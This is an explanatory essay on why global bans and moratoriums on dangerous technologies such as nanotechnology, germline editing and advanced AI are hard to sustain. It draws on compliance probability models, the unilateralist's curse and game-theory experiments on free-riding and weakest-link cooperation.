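# Proposals that need everyone's cooperation, and the case of giving up a valuable technology for good

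## What does it mean for a proposal to need everyone's cooperation?

Some proposals for reducing a large risk succeed only if every actor able to cause the harm holds back. The standard example is a permanent, worldwide ban on a profitable technology. If a hundred laboratories could build the technology and ninety-nine refrain, the hundredth can still build it, and for some technologies that is enough to undo the effort. Writers on humanity's long-term future therefore discount such proposals, sometimes entirely. Much of their discussion concerns existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

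Some worldwide bans can work even when not everyone complies. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that imperfectly enforced regulation may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals. But with destructive nanobots, microscopic robots that copy themselves in the natural environment and could eat up the biosphere, he wrote that "even a single breach could be terminal."

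The harm adds up differently in the two cases. Damage to the ozone layer grows with the total quantity of chemicals in the air. If the makers of 95% of those chemicals stop, the world avoids roughly 95% of the new damage, and the remaining makers can join later. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, could therefore work without every maker taking part from the start. Nanobots multiply by themselves, so the number of laboratories that release them hardly matters. If 95 of 100 capable laboratories comply, any one of the other five can still cause the entire loss.

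Bostrom claimed that preventing the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential is "probably impossible". He also claimed that a watertight ban would be extremely difficult to achieve, at least in a world with many autonomous powers and relatively little surveillance, and for technologies that do not rely on rare materials or large factories. That last condition excludes nuclear weapons, which need rare isotopes and conspicuous plants that inspectors can look for. Bostrom expected nanotechnology to need neither.

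### Unanimous, majoritarian and local strategies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, turned this kind of contrast into a classification. It appears in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 and published in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

A strategy is unanimous if a single defector or a small group can make it fail catastrophically. Yudkowsky's example is halting an undesirable technology altogether. In that case, a defector is any actor that develops or uses the technology despite the ban, whether or not it signed an agreement.

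A majoritarian strategy needs most, but not all, members of a large existing group to act in a particular way, such as most of a legislature or most countries in the United Nations. A law requiring AI researchers to report publicly how they keep their systems safe would be one example. Some dangerous systems would evade the law, but it could still work if the safe majority could protect people from them.

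A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a specific task. A typical example is speeding up a desirable technology, which one well-funded team can do without asking anyone.

Yudkowsky called unanimous strategies "unworkable" and majoritarian ones sometimes workable, given decades of effort. Even that may be too optimistic, because history books focus on the movements that had an impact and omit the far larger number that came to nothing. He considered local strategies the most plausible. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but it is vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

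This ranking measures only how hard it is to get people to cooperate, not how likely a plan is to succeed. At the time, Yudkowsky favoured a local strategy of making sure the first powerful AI was a "Friendly" one, which would protect humanity from any hostile AI that followed. That required very few partners, but they had to solve an extremely difficult technical problem on the first try.

Whether a strategy needs everyone's cooperation depends more on the technology than on the proposal's wording. An ozone treaty may invite every country to sign and still be majoritarian in practice. A majoritarian strategy works only where no single defector could cause a global catastrophe. Yudkowsky argued that, for AI, human decisions can no more change whether one could than they can change the speed of light. For other dangers the comparison goes too far, since people can sometimes build defences.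 Bostrom discussed a "nanotech immune system" that would protect against simple replicators. If it worked, a single release would no longer cause a global catastrophe, and a rule that most actors obeyed might be enough.

Yudkowsky compares the hopeless case to drawing cards from a deck. In this case, one AI can destroy humanity despite everything that Friendly AIs do to prevent it, and no AI can stop researchers from building one system after another. Each new AI is like a card drawn from the top of the deck, and the ace of clubs is the one that kills everybody. Early luck only delays the disaster, because that card will turn up if the drawing continues. With an ordinary shuffled deck, the chance that it has appeared is about 19% after ten cards, 50% after twenty-six and 100% after fifty-two.

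The image depends on both assumptions, because without the first the bad card does only limited damage, and without the second something can stop the deal. Yudkowsky thought the combination unlikely, and added that humanity would be doomed if it held. The same reasoning counts against a plan to build only AIs that choose to stay below a fixed level of ability. If those AIs cannot defeat or prevent more capable ones, other people can still build them. A worldwide ban is an attempt to stop this by common consent, and it needs everyone's cooperation because anyone able to build such AIs could carry on.

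### Agreement, compliance and restraint

"Everyone must cooperate" can mean that everyone must agree to a rule, that everyone must comply with it, or that everyone capable of the dangerous act must refrain from doing it. Only the third prevents the harm. Agreement and compliance are ways to bring about that restraint, but they don't guarantee it, and people may refrain without them.

The computer scientist Bill Joy recalled in *Wired* (2000) that the United States gave up developing biological weapons without preconditions and without waiting for other countries to agree. The reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy to copy, so developing them would add to the threats against the country itself. An international convention followed in 1972.

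A treaty can also fail when every signatory keeps it, because a country outside it may build what it forbids. Bostrom asked what safety the world would gain if a majority of countries passed and enforced laws against a destructive form of nanotechnology and some less scrupulous countries went ahead. Paying holdouts, the actors that refuse to join, may not work. Each has a reason to bargain for more, and the bargaining can fail even when all would be better off inside the treaty. However, a country with no laboratory able to do the work can stay outside without endangering anyone.

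Heritable genome editing, which changes sperm, eggs or embryos so that descendants may inherit the result, shows how much these requirements can differ. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that in 2015 the organising committee of the first international summit on human genome editing, speaking only for itself, held that heritable use should be off limits for the time being. Three years later, at the second summit, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had secretly edited twin embryos to make them resistant to HIV. *Evolved Eugenics and Reinforcement of "Othering"*, written after the third summit in 2023, argues that the safeguard was weak because it was not binding and relied on scientists' good faith. There was no treaty for He Jiankui to break, only a widely shared view, and one capable person was enough to act against it.

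A binding treaty might not have changed the outcome. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, argue that neither an international moratorium nor hard law is likely to achieve its aims in this field. They favour building a consensus among the researchers and clinicians directly involved, supported by existing indirect regulation. This approach focuses on the people able to do the editing. It doesn't solve the problem of a lone researcher who rejects the consensus, but in this field that problem is survivable. He Jiankui's experiment caused an international outcry and did not end the norm against heritable editing. In Bostrom's terms, this makes heritable editing much closer to the ozone case than to the nanobots.

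Every actor capable of using the technology therefore has to refrain, and the number of capable actors can grow. In Bostrom's nanotechnology scenario, the capability starts in one leading laboratory and spreads to others because most of the underlying research is in the open literature. It then reaches rogue states, hate groups and perhaps eventually lone individuals. Most of these later actors would never be party to a treaty between governments.

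### Permanent bans, moratoriums and slowdowns

Relinquishment is a deliberate decision not to develop or use a technology that could be built. Joy established the word in this debate and used it broadly, to mean limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His targets were genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He arrived at relinquishment by elimination, because he judged that defensive shields would be at least as dangerous as what they guarded against and that fleeing into space would leave most people behind. One actor can relinquish a technology alone, as the United States did with biological weapons, but the technology will be absent from the world only if everyone relinquishes it.

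A moratorium is a halt that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. Bostrom described one as an emergency measure for nanotechnology. Suppose a laboratory has just built an assembler, a device that can make a wide range of objects to atomic precision. Bostrom proposed limits on the uses of assemblers, rather than a ban on the devices themselves, with thorough monitoring until reliable defences were in place. The limits would have to bind every country for as long as they lasted, by force if necessary. A moratorium on this kind of technology needs everyone's cooperation just as a permanent ban does, but for a shorter time.

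The choice of condition matters because a moratorium whose condition is never met becomes a permanent ban that nobody decided on. Under the 2015 statement, heritable editing was to wait for answers on safety and efficacy and then for a consensus in favour. Eleven years later, there is still no settled view. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew the section on heritable editing from its 2024 guidelines after scientists, ethicists and patient advocates objected. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes a national consultation that has only just begun.

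Slowing a technology takes less cooperation than halting it, because partial cooperation still causes some delay. If half the funders and laboratories hold back, the field moves more slowly. Yudkowsky accordingly classed slowing a dangerous technology as a difficult majoritarian strategy, whereas halting one "tends to require" a unanimous one. But if a single group is far ahead and relies little on the others, nearly all the delay depends on whether that group holds back.

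Bans also differ in what they forbid. The 2015 committee wanted laboratory research on human germline cells to continue under legal and ethical oversight, but wanted nobody to start a pregnancy with the results. A ban on use is easier to accept because it spares work that may have medical value and leaves open the question of whether the technology is wanted. But it lets the capability grow. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports research with a newer editing technique that may make it possible to engineer embryos. Each such advance makes the rule easier to break for anyone inclined to ignore it. A ban on research keeps the rule harder to break, but it forbids far more activity by far more people, and most of that activity is harmless.

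### What commercial value and permanence add

Commercial value makes universal restraint harder, partly by increasing the number of actors involved. Joy pointed out that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons came largely out of government laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for sale. Commercial value also makes cheating harder to detect. Joy argued that verification becomes more difficult in proportion to how hard it is to tell forbidden activity from legitimate activity. In 1945 it was reasonably easy to tell the two apart, and radioactivity was simple to measure. An inspector looking for forbidden genetics or robotics would have to search ordinary businesses, which have trade secrets to protect and strong reasons to object. Joy was more hopeful than Bostrom about much the same facts, and considered the problem difficult but solvable, given new protections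 for intellectual property and scientists willing to blow the whistle.

Permanence adds a separate difficulty, because a yearly risk of breach that looks tolerable over a decade becomes close to a certainty over a long enough future. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine people who do not age, so that at 100 they have the death rate of a 15-year-old. They would still eventually die in an accident, and to last a million years they would have to reduce the yearly chance of one almost to zero. A permanent ban would have to reduce the yearly chance of a breach in the same way.

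The ban also becomes harder to maintain over time, as equipment gets cheaper, neighbouring sciences advance, and people born after it began acquire the means to break it. A ban can't easily recover from a leak either. Joy contrasts uranium, which must be mined and refined, with ideas, which can be copied freely once they are out.

### The penalty as a discount

All this bears on how much a proposal is worth. The penalty is the reduction in a proposal's expected value that comes from needing every capable actor to comply. Let V be the value of the proposal if every capable actor refrains, L its value if somebody does not, and q the probability that all of them refrain. The expected value is qV + (1 − q)L. Had restraint been certain it would have been V, and the difference is the penalty:

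penalty = (1 − q) × (V − L)

The formula multiplies the chance of a breach by the loss it causes, so the penalty is small if either is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two bans are each worth 100 if they hold perfectly. The first covers an ozone-destroying chemical. Someone will almost certainly cheat, so q, the chance that the ban holds, is 0.05, but cheating on a modest scale leaves 95 of the 100 intact. The penalty is 0.95 × 5, or a little under 5. The second ban covers a self-replicating device, and a breach leaves nothing. Even with a 90% chance of holding, this ban carries a penalty of 10, and at the ozone ban's 5% chance the penalty would be 95. The likelihood of cheating is therefore a poor guide by itself. L, the value left after a breach, can also fall below zero, for instance if a ban removes the careful developers and leaves the field to reckless ones. The loss from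 a breach is then greater than the ban's value if it held.

Saying that a proposal should be heavily discounted is a weaker claim than saying it is impossible, and the two lead to different decisions. If the proposal is impossible, q is zero and the proposal is worth nothing however much is at stake, so there is no point in comparing it with anything. If q is 0.05, the ban on the replicating device is still worth 5. Whether pursuing it is a good use of effort depends on the alternatives. The ban is a better choice than a local project that takes the same effort and has a 3% chance of giving the same protection, but a worse choice than one with a 10% chance.

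Yudkowsky's "unworkable" is a claim of impossibility, but his argument doesn't prove that. The deck of cards shows that disaster follows if the dealing never stops, but not how likely people are to stop it. Yudkowsky later supported an international treaty against building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. That position makes little sense if q is zero, but it is reasonable if q is small and the other options look worse.

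## How fast does the chance of success fall as more actors must comply for longer?

The size of the penalty depends on q, the chance that every capable actor refrains. The simplest way to estimate q is to suppose that each actor decides independently and complies with the same probability, p. With n actors, the chance that all of them comply is p multiplied by itself n times:

q = pⁿ

The probabilities used here, in this formula and the calculations that build on it, are illustrative. Suppose 20 actors could build a banned technology and each has a 95% chance of complying. Then q is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the ban will probably fail even though any given actor will almost certainly comply.

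A plan that tolerates a few defectors is far more likely to succeed with the same 20 actors. Suppose it still works if one or two of them defect. The chance of no defectors is 0.358, of exactly one 0.377, and of exactly two 0.189, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.92, compared with 0.36 if everyone must comply. Each actor's chance of complying is unchanged, so the whole difference comes from tolerating up to two defectors. This is why it matters so much whether a strategy requires unanimity or only a majority.

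Real actors are not equally reliable, and the least reliable one affects the result most. If 19 actors each comply with probability 0.99 and the last with probability 0.5, all 20 comply with probability 0.41. Making the 19 perfectly reliable would raise that only to 0.5, while bringing the doubtful one up to 0.99 would raise it to 0.82. This is a weakest-link problem, in which the outcome for all depends on the least cooperative participant. Diplomats can therefore improve the odds more by working on the doubtful country than on the other 19.

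Treating every actor as average overstates the chance of success. The average reliability in that group is about 0.97, and 20 actors who each complied with exactly the average probability would have a 0.50 chance of success instead of 0.41. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, makes the same point about a world in which many people can destroy civilisation. For a given average, differences between them shorten the expected survival time. In the extreme case, one person acquires the skill in order to use it, and everyone else's restraint makes no difference.

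### How long a ban lasts

A ban also has to hold year after year. Sotos's model covers this with two quantities: E, the number of actors who could each cause the catastrophe, and P, the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance of getting through y years is

(1 − P)^(E × y)

The same formula applies to a ban that a single breach would end. Suppose each of 20 actors has a 1 in 2,000 chance of breaking the ban in any year. The chance of a breach is then about 1% a year, so the ban has a 37% chance of lasting a century and under a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. This ban is nearly the same as the one in the first example, because each actor has about a 95% chance of complying for a hundred years.

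A ban that eventually fails still delays the technology. At a 1% yearly risk of a breach, the average wait is 100 years, but half of such bans would fail within 69 years and about one in ten within the first decade. The value of the delay depends on what people do with it. If a reliable defence would take 20 years to develop, this ban has an 82% chance of lasting long enough. A late breach may also leave much more value intact than an early one. For biotechnology, Sotos recommends the stricter approach of comparing the time needed to develop a defence with the time it takes for the accumulated risk to reach just 1%.

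A permanent ban has no end date, so its yearly risk of failure has to keep falling. The philosopher Toby Ord shows the difference this makes for existential risk in *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage that *What is existential security* quotes. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is better than 90%.

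Even if the risk of a breach falls every year, it may fall too slowly for the ban to last. Suppose the chance of a breach is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third, and so on. The risk approaches zero, but the yearly risks add up without limit, so the ban eventually fails. The table compares this slow decline with a constant risk and with Ord's pattern applied to years instead of centuries, all starting at 1%.

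| Yearly risk of a breach (illustrative) | Chance of lasting 20 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100, then 1 in 101, then 1 in 102 | 83% | 50% | 17% |
| Falls by a tenth each year | 92% | 90% | 90% |

The three kinds are hard to tell apart over 20 years, so a ban's early record is little help in identifying which kind it is. Ord suggests that a falling risk may be easier to achieve than it sounds, because some actions, such as building institutions that manage risk, lower the risk in many later periods at once. For a ban, a falling risk would mean that each generation found the rule easier to keep than the previous one did.

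The one exception is a ban that only has to last until some fixed end, because then a tiny constant risk is acceptable. *What is existential security* gives the example of a yearly risk of 1 in 100 trillion, which adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years. No human institution has come close to being that reliable.

### When actors don't decide independently

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that actors decide independently. In practice, governments and scientists watch each other, read the same news and worry about the same accidents. A shared norm, a shared scare or a dominant power that punishes violators can push them all in the same direction.

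If we don't assume that actors decide independently, the probability that 20 actors all comply can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95 when each complies 95% of the time. It is 0.95 if they always act together, so that either all comply or all defect. It is 0 if exactly one actor defects each time, with each equally likely to be the one, because the ban then never holds.

Realistic cases lie in between, and in most of them the chance that everyone complies is probably higher than the simple product. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a strong norm takes hold. Each actor complies with probability 0.99 if it does and 0.59 if it doesn't. Each actor's overall chance of complying is still 95%, but the chance that all 20 comply is now 0.74, about twice the 0.36 that independence gives. The plan with room for two defectors succeeds with probability 0.90, slightly less than under independence, because about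 eight actors defect together when the norm fails. Correlation therefore removes most of the advantage of tolerating defectors, and simple multiplication is likely to exaggerate the penalty for requiring everyone to comply.

However, correlation can't make up for a single unreliable actor. The chance that everyone complies is never higher than the chance that the least reliable actor does. If one of 20 actors has a 0.5 chance of complying, a norm can raise the overall chance above 0.5 only by making that actor more likely to comply.

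The yearly calculation has a similar weakness, because it treats the risk of a breach as a known number. If the true risk were equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year, the average would still be 1%, but the chance of a ban lasting a century would rise from 37% to 53%, and the chance of it lasting 500 years from under 1% to 30%. Almost all the bans that lasted 500 years would be ones with the lower risk. This follows a general result by Sozou, which *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* applies to how people and animals value delayed rewards. A known, constant risk of loss makes the expected value of a future reward fall exponentially with delay, while uncertainty about the risk makes it fall more slowly.

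By the same reasoning, the longer a ban survives, the more likely it is to be the sturdy kind. In this example, a century without a breach raises that probability from 50% to 86%. But this holds only if conditions stay the same. A century in which hardly anyone could build the technology is weak evidence about the next one, in which thousands of people might be able to.

### The number of capable actors

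The n in the formula is the number of actors able to break the ban, not the number that signed it. If each complies with probability 0.95, the chance that all comply is 0.36 with 20 actors, 0.13 with 40 and 0.006 with 100. To keep the chance at 0.36 with 100 actors, each would have to comply with probability 0.99. As a rule of thumb, if ten times as many actors can break a ban, each must be a tenth as likely to do so to keep the same chance of full compliance.

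In Sotos's model, a civilisation with an even chance of lasting 600 years has an even chance of lasting only about 190 if the number of dangerous actors grows by 1% a year. If the number of actors grew by 5% a year, the ban with a 1% yearly risk would have an even chance of lasting about 30 years instead of 69. After 30 years, the original 20 actors would have become about 90.

Sotos puts the number of people able to end civilisation with nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. The number could be much larger for biotechnology. He searched PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and counted more than 1.5 million author names, almost 180,000 of them on five or more articles. This is a generous proxy, since Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms, and writing an article on gene sequencing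 is a long way from making and spreading a weapon. But if a million people had the means, each would need a yearly chance of misuse below one in a billion to keep the total risk under 1% over just ten years, and Sotos doubts that human nature allows a chance that low.

The number of actors who must comply usually grows because costs fall. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper AI training. More actors can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and those who could already afford it get a better model for the same money (the performance effect). So the richest developers tend to reach a dangerous ability first, and many others reach it later. In the period between, a ban would need the cooperation of only a handful of actors, but the faster costs fall, the shorter that period is.

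Better methods can shorten it as much as cheaper machines can. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what AI models can do (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Joy's contrast between uranium and ideas applies here too, because chips have to come from a factory, whereas anyone who already has enough chips can use a published algorithm.

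Defences such as Bostrom's nanotech immune system would lower E, because in Sotos's model E excludes actors whose weapons no longer work. A vaccine that reached everyone in time would likewise remove actors who relied on the virus it protects against.

### The unilateralist's curse

A defector need not be greedy or reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that a group of well-meaning actors will tend to do too much if any one of them can act alone. In one of its hypothetical examples, 20 technologically advanced countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth judges that spraying would do more good than harm and goes ahead, changing the climate for everyone.

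In their model, an initiative has a true value V for the common good, which nobody knows. Each of N agents forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and no more likely to be too high than too low. Let V be negative, so that the right decision is to do nothing, and let p now stand for the chance that one agent mistakenly thinks the initiative is good. The chance that at least one of them acts is

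1 − (1 − p)^N

This is the compliance formula again, with honest mistakes in place of cheating. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the harm is as large as a typical error, and a single agent wrongly acts about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that somebody acts is about 50%, and with 20 it is 97%. The group's average opinion may be very accurate, but the outcome depends entirely on the most optimistic member. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

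The curse is strongest where the harm is in dispute. If the harm is three times the size of a typical error instead of equal to it, the chance that any of the 20 acts falls to about 3%. Well-meaning actors are therefore much less likely to break a ban on something that nearly everyone can see is disastrous than a ban on something whose dangers experts argue about. The dangers of new technologies with large promised benefits are usually disputed.

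Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an initiative, as with treaties that take effect only after every signatory has ratified. Suppose a ban would truly be good, with a value of +1, and 20 countries judge it with the same errors as before. Each supports it with probability 0.84, so all 20 support it only 3% of the time. If the ban needs unanimous consent, the country most pessimistic about the treaty can stop it from starting, and even if it starts, the country most optimistic about the technology can later bring it down.

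### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy. An agent who could act alone, or block others alone, should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this.

Agents can pool their information and discuss it, although this is slow, may not produce agreement, and doesn't help when sharing the information is itself dangerous. Each agent can also correct its own judgement by considering that its decision matters only if nobody else would act, in which case the others have probably seen something discouraging. Bostrom and colleagues calculate a version where good and bad initiatives are equally common beforehand, and find that each of four agents should act only if its estimate of the initiative's value is above 1, rather than above 0. If the true value is −1, that rule cuts the chance that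 somebody acts from about 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, somebody still acts 94% of the time.

The third way is to keep one's own opinion but leave the decision to a group, a law or a vote, following the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought." American microbiologists did roughly this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference agreed on guidelines the next year. National laws help less with international dangers, because if every country defers to its own law, the most permissive country decides for the world.

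*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* examines the self-correcting agents more closely. If they all treated the others' silence as a bad sign, they would all stay silent regardless of their evidence, and their silence would then carry no information. The stable outcome is for agents with a favourable impression to act only some of the time. With 15 agents whose impressions are right 75% of the time, each should act on a favourable impression with a probability of about 15%. Naive agents in that position would go ahead with a harmful project 99% of the time, compared with about 43% for self-correcting agents. A majority vote would go wrong in about 2% of cases, provided the losers accept the result.

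Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society already manages the problem in many areas. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch such dangers. Similarly, countries negotiate about pollution for years until the powerful ones agree, at least grudgingly. He expects the curse to matter most for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI is all three. People also tend to propose worldwide bans in these areas.

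In a more hostile reply, *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, Hornbein (2020) argues that people who acted against the majority have done far more good than harm, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress everywhere. His examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues had already raised this objection, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They answered that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that other pressures to conform may have been so strong in the past that the curse did some good by offsetting them.

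Hornbein is persuasive about ordinary innovation, where a mistake does limited damage and others can correct it. His evidence is much less informative about technologies that could cause a global catastrophe. If one person's error had ended civilisation, nobody would be here to study it, so the historical record would look encouraging whether or not such errors were likely. He allows for more caution with weapons technology, although he thinks well-meaning individuals are a minor part of that problem.

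A commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* points out that if 90% of a population takes its opinions from one guru, the majority view is really a single opinion, and deferring to it corrects no errors. Shared beliefs therefore make a ban more likely to hold, but they also make the agreement behind it weaker evidence that the ban is right. The commenter advises people to form their opinions independently and then act together.

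Another comment notes that the model applies only when every agent aims at the common good. A company or government that expects to profit from a banned technology has a reason to go ahead even when its estimate of the harm is correct. Better information and votes among well-meaning experts are not enough to stop such an actor.

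## Why would anyone refuse or cheat if all would gain from a ban?

Actors may refuse or cheat even when a ban would leave every one of them better off, counting lost profits. Their reasons depend on how much good one actor's restraint does by itself. In what economists call a free-rider game, each actor that abstains helps everyone a little, while in a weakest-link game, abstaining helps only if everybody does it.

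### The free-rider game

Suppose 20 actors could each develop a technology that does moderate harm to all of them. Each actor that abstains gives every actor, itself included, a benefit b of 0.3, and gives up a profit c of 1. If all 20 abstain, each gains 20 × 0.3 − 1 = 5, for a total of 100. But an actor that goes ahead while the other 19 abstain gains 19 × 0.3 = 5.7. Whatever the others do, an actor that abstains gives up 1 and gets back only 0.3.

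This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the two-player game by the order of four payoffs. A player does best by defecting alone, second best when everyone cooperates, third best when everyone defects, and worst by cooperating alone. Here those payoffs are 5.7, 5, 0 and −0.7.

Some actors may still abstain if they can form a coalition and decide together. A coalition of k members gains from abstaining only if 0.3k is more than 1, so it needs at least four. With four, each member gains 0.2 and each outsider gains 1.2. No member wants to leave, because the other three would then find abstaining unprofitable and stop, and the leaver would get nothing. No outsider wants to join, because a fifth member would get 0.5 instead of 1.2. The coalition therefore produces 20 of the 100 available units of gain, and most of those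 20 go to outsiders.

Making abstention more valuable does not fix this. The table keeps the cost at 1 and changes only the benefit.

| Benefit to each actor from one abstainer | Members of the stable coalition | Total gain secured | Total gain available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 17 of 20 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 4 of 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 20 | 22 | 220 |

Nearly everyone joins the coalition when there is almost nothing to gain. When each abstention is very valuable, two members are enough for those who join to gain more than they lose, and the other 18 have no reason to help.

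The economist Scott Barrett reached a similar result for environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He assumed that no outside authority can enforce a treaty, so countries must want to keep it. One of his two models solves jointly for how many countries sign, what they agree to and what the others do. In the other, countries deal with each other indefinitely, and a threat to punish a cheat is credible only if the countries making it would not rather renegotiate. In both models, when many countries share the resource, a treaty achieves little more than no treaty would.

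A paper from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, works through a version of the first model. All countries are identical and benefit equally from every unit of pollution that anyone cuts, but each further cut costs a country more. Signatories maximise their joint gain, each other country maximises its own, and any country may join or leave. With ten countries, three sign. Their treaty raises total net benefits from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would bring 200,000, so the treaty captures about 12% of the possible improvement. A fourth country would gain 5,600 by signing, compared with 6,200 by staying out.

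In the model, when a member leaves the treaty, the others punish it by cutting their own pollution less. This punishment is weak in a large group, because one departure affects the others so little that it is in their interest to relax their cuts only slightly, and the country that left hardly suffers. With other cost and benefit curves, the number of signatories can be anywhere from none to all. The model also treats countries as identical, which they are not, and leaves out trade sanctions and other ways of putting pressure on outsiders. But its main result still holds when the curves are changed. When there are many countries, a treaty attracts wide membership only if it has little to achieve.

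### When a single breach ruins everything

Anyone who builds a self-replicating device that could destroy the biosphere ends the safety that the others' restraint provides, so a ban on such a device differs from the free-rider game, in which a cheat goes on enjoying what the others provide. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) analysed public goods of this kind, where the smallest individual contribution sets the amount that everyone gets. Each person then has a veto over the total, and contributions fall short by much less than they do when the amounts add up. Hirshleifer thought this might explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the idea on volunteers, and the results strongly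 supported it.

Mistrust remains, however. Let B be what a perfect ban is worth to each actor and c the cost of abstaining, and suppose a breach leaves the ban worth nothing. An actor whose confidence that all the others will abstain is q can expect qB − c from abstaining and 0 from going ahead. It should therefore abstain only if

q > c / B

If an actor would give up a fifth as much by abstaining as it would gain from a perfect ban, it needs only 20% confidence that all 19 others will abstain, or about 92% in each if they decide independently. If it would give up four fifths as much, it needs 80% confidence in the whole group, or about 98.8% in each. An actor that believes each of the others is 95% likely to abstain, again independently, is 38% confident that all 19 will. It therefore abstains in the first case and goes ahead in the second, although a perfect ban would benefit it in both.

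Universal abstention and universal defection are therefore both stable, and the actors' expectations determine which one occurs. An actor that doesn't want to build the technology may build it because it expects others to, and the others may build it for the same reason. The problem is worse if actors know only their own costs. Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that even the best stable outcome of such a weakest-link game is then inefficient.

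Restraint can also come in degrees, as when countries choose how strictly to regulate a field. In a correction to his article, Hirshleifer (1985) showed that when two people want different amounts of a weakest-link good, the one who wants less determines the amount, because anything the other adds beyond that is wasted. Likewise, the country that prefers the loosest limits would set the level of safety for all.

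### How large groups lose trust

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran a weakest-link game with seven groups of 14 to 16 people. In each of ten rounds, every player chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A player's earnings in dollars were

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

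Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. After each round, the players learned the lowest number and could adjust their choices.

The lowest number in a group was never above 4, and from the fourth round on it was 1 in all seven groups. But when the same two people played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs reached a lowest number of 7. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber combined these results with those of later experiments, using the lowest number in the fifth round.

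| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Cooperation can be harder in large groups even if their members are no less trustworthy. Choosing 7 instead of 1 costs 60 cents and brings in $1.20 if everyone else chooses 7, so it makes sense for a player who is at least 50% confident that they all will. That takes 50% confidence in the other person in a pair, but about 95.5% confidence in each of the 15 strangers in a group of 16.

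In one variation, the experimenters removed the cost of choosing a high number, and the players soon settled on 7. When the experimenters restored the cost, the choices collapsed again, even in groups that had just been coordinating perfectly. Similarly, if everyone keeps a ban while the technology is unprofitable, that may be poor evidence of what they will do once it can make money.

Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, reviewed the later experiments and concluded that such failures are probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Groups do better if they are small, their members can communicate, or the best outcome pays much more than the safe one. But communication does not always work. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2011), in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, describe an experiment in which groups of nine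 announced their intentions before every round, yet only one group in eight had all its members choosing 7 throughout. In their own experiment, reading aloud a message that told everyone to choose the highest number was enough for groups that stayed together, but groups whose membership kept changing needed a cash bonus.

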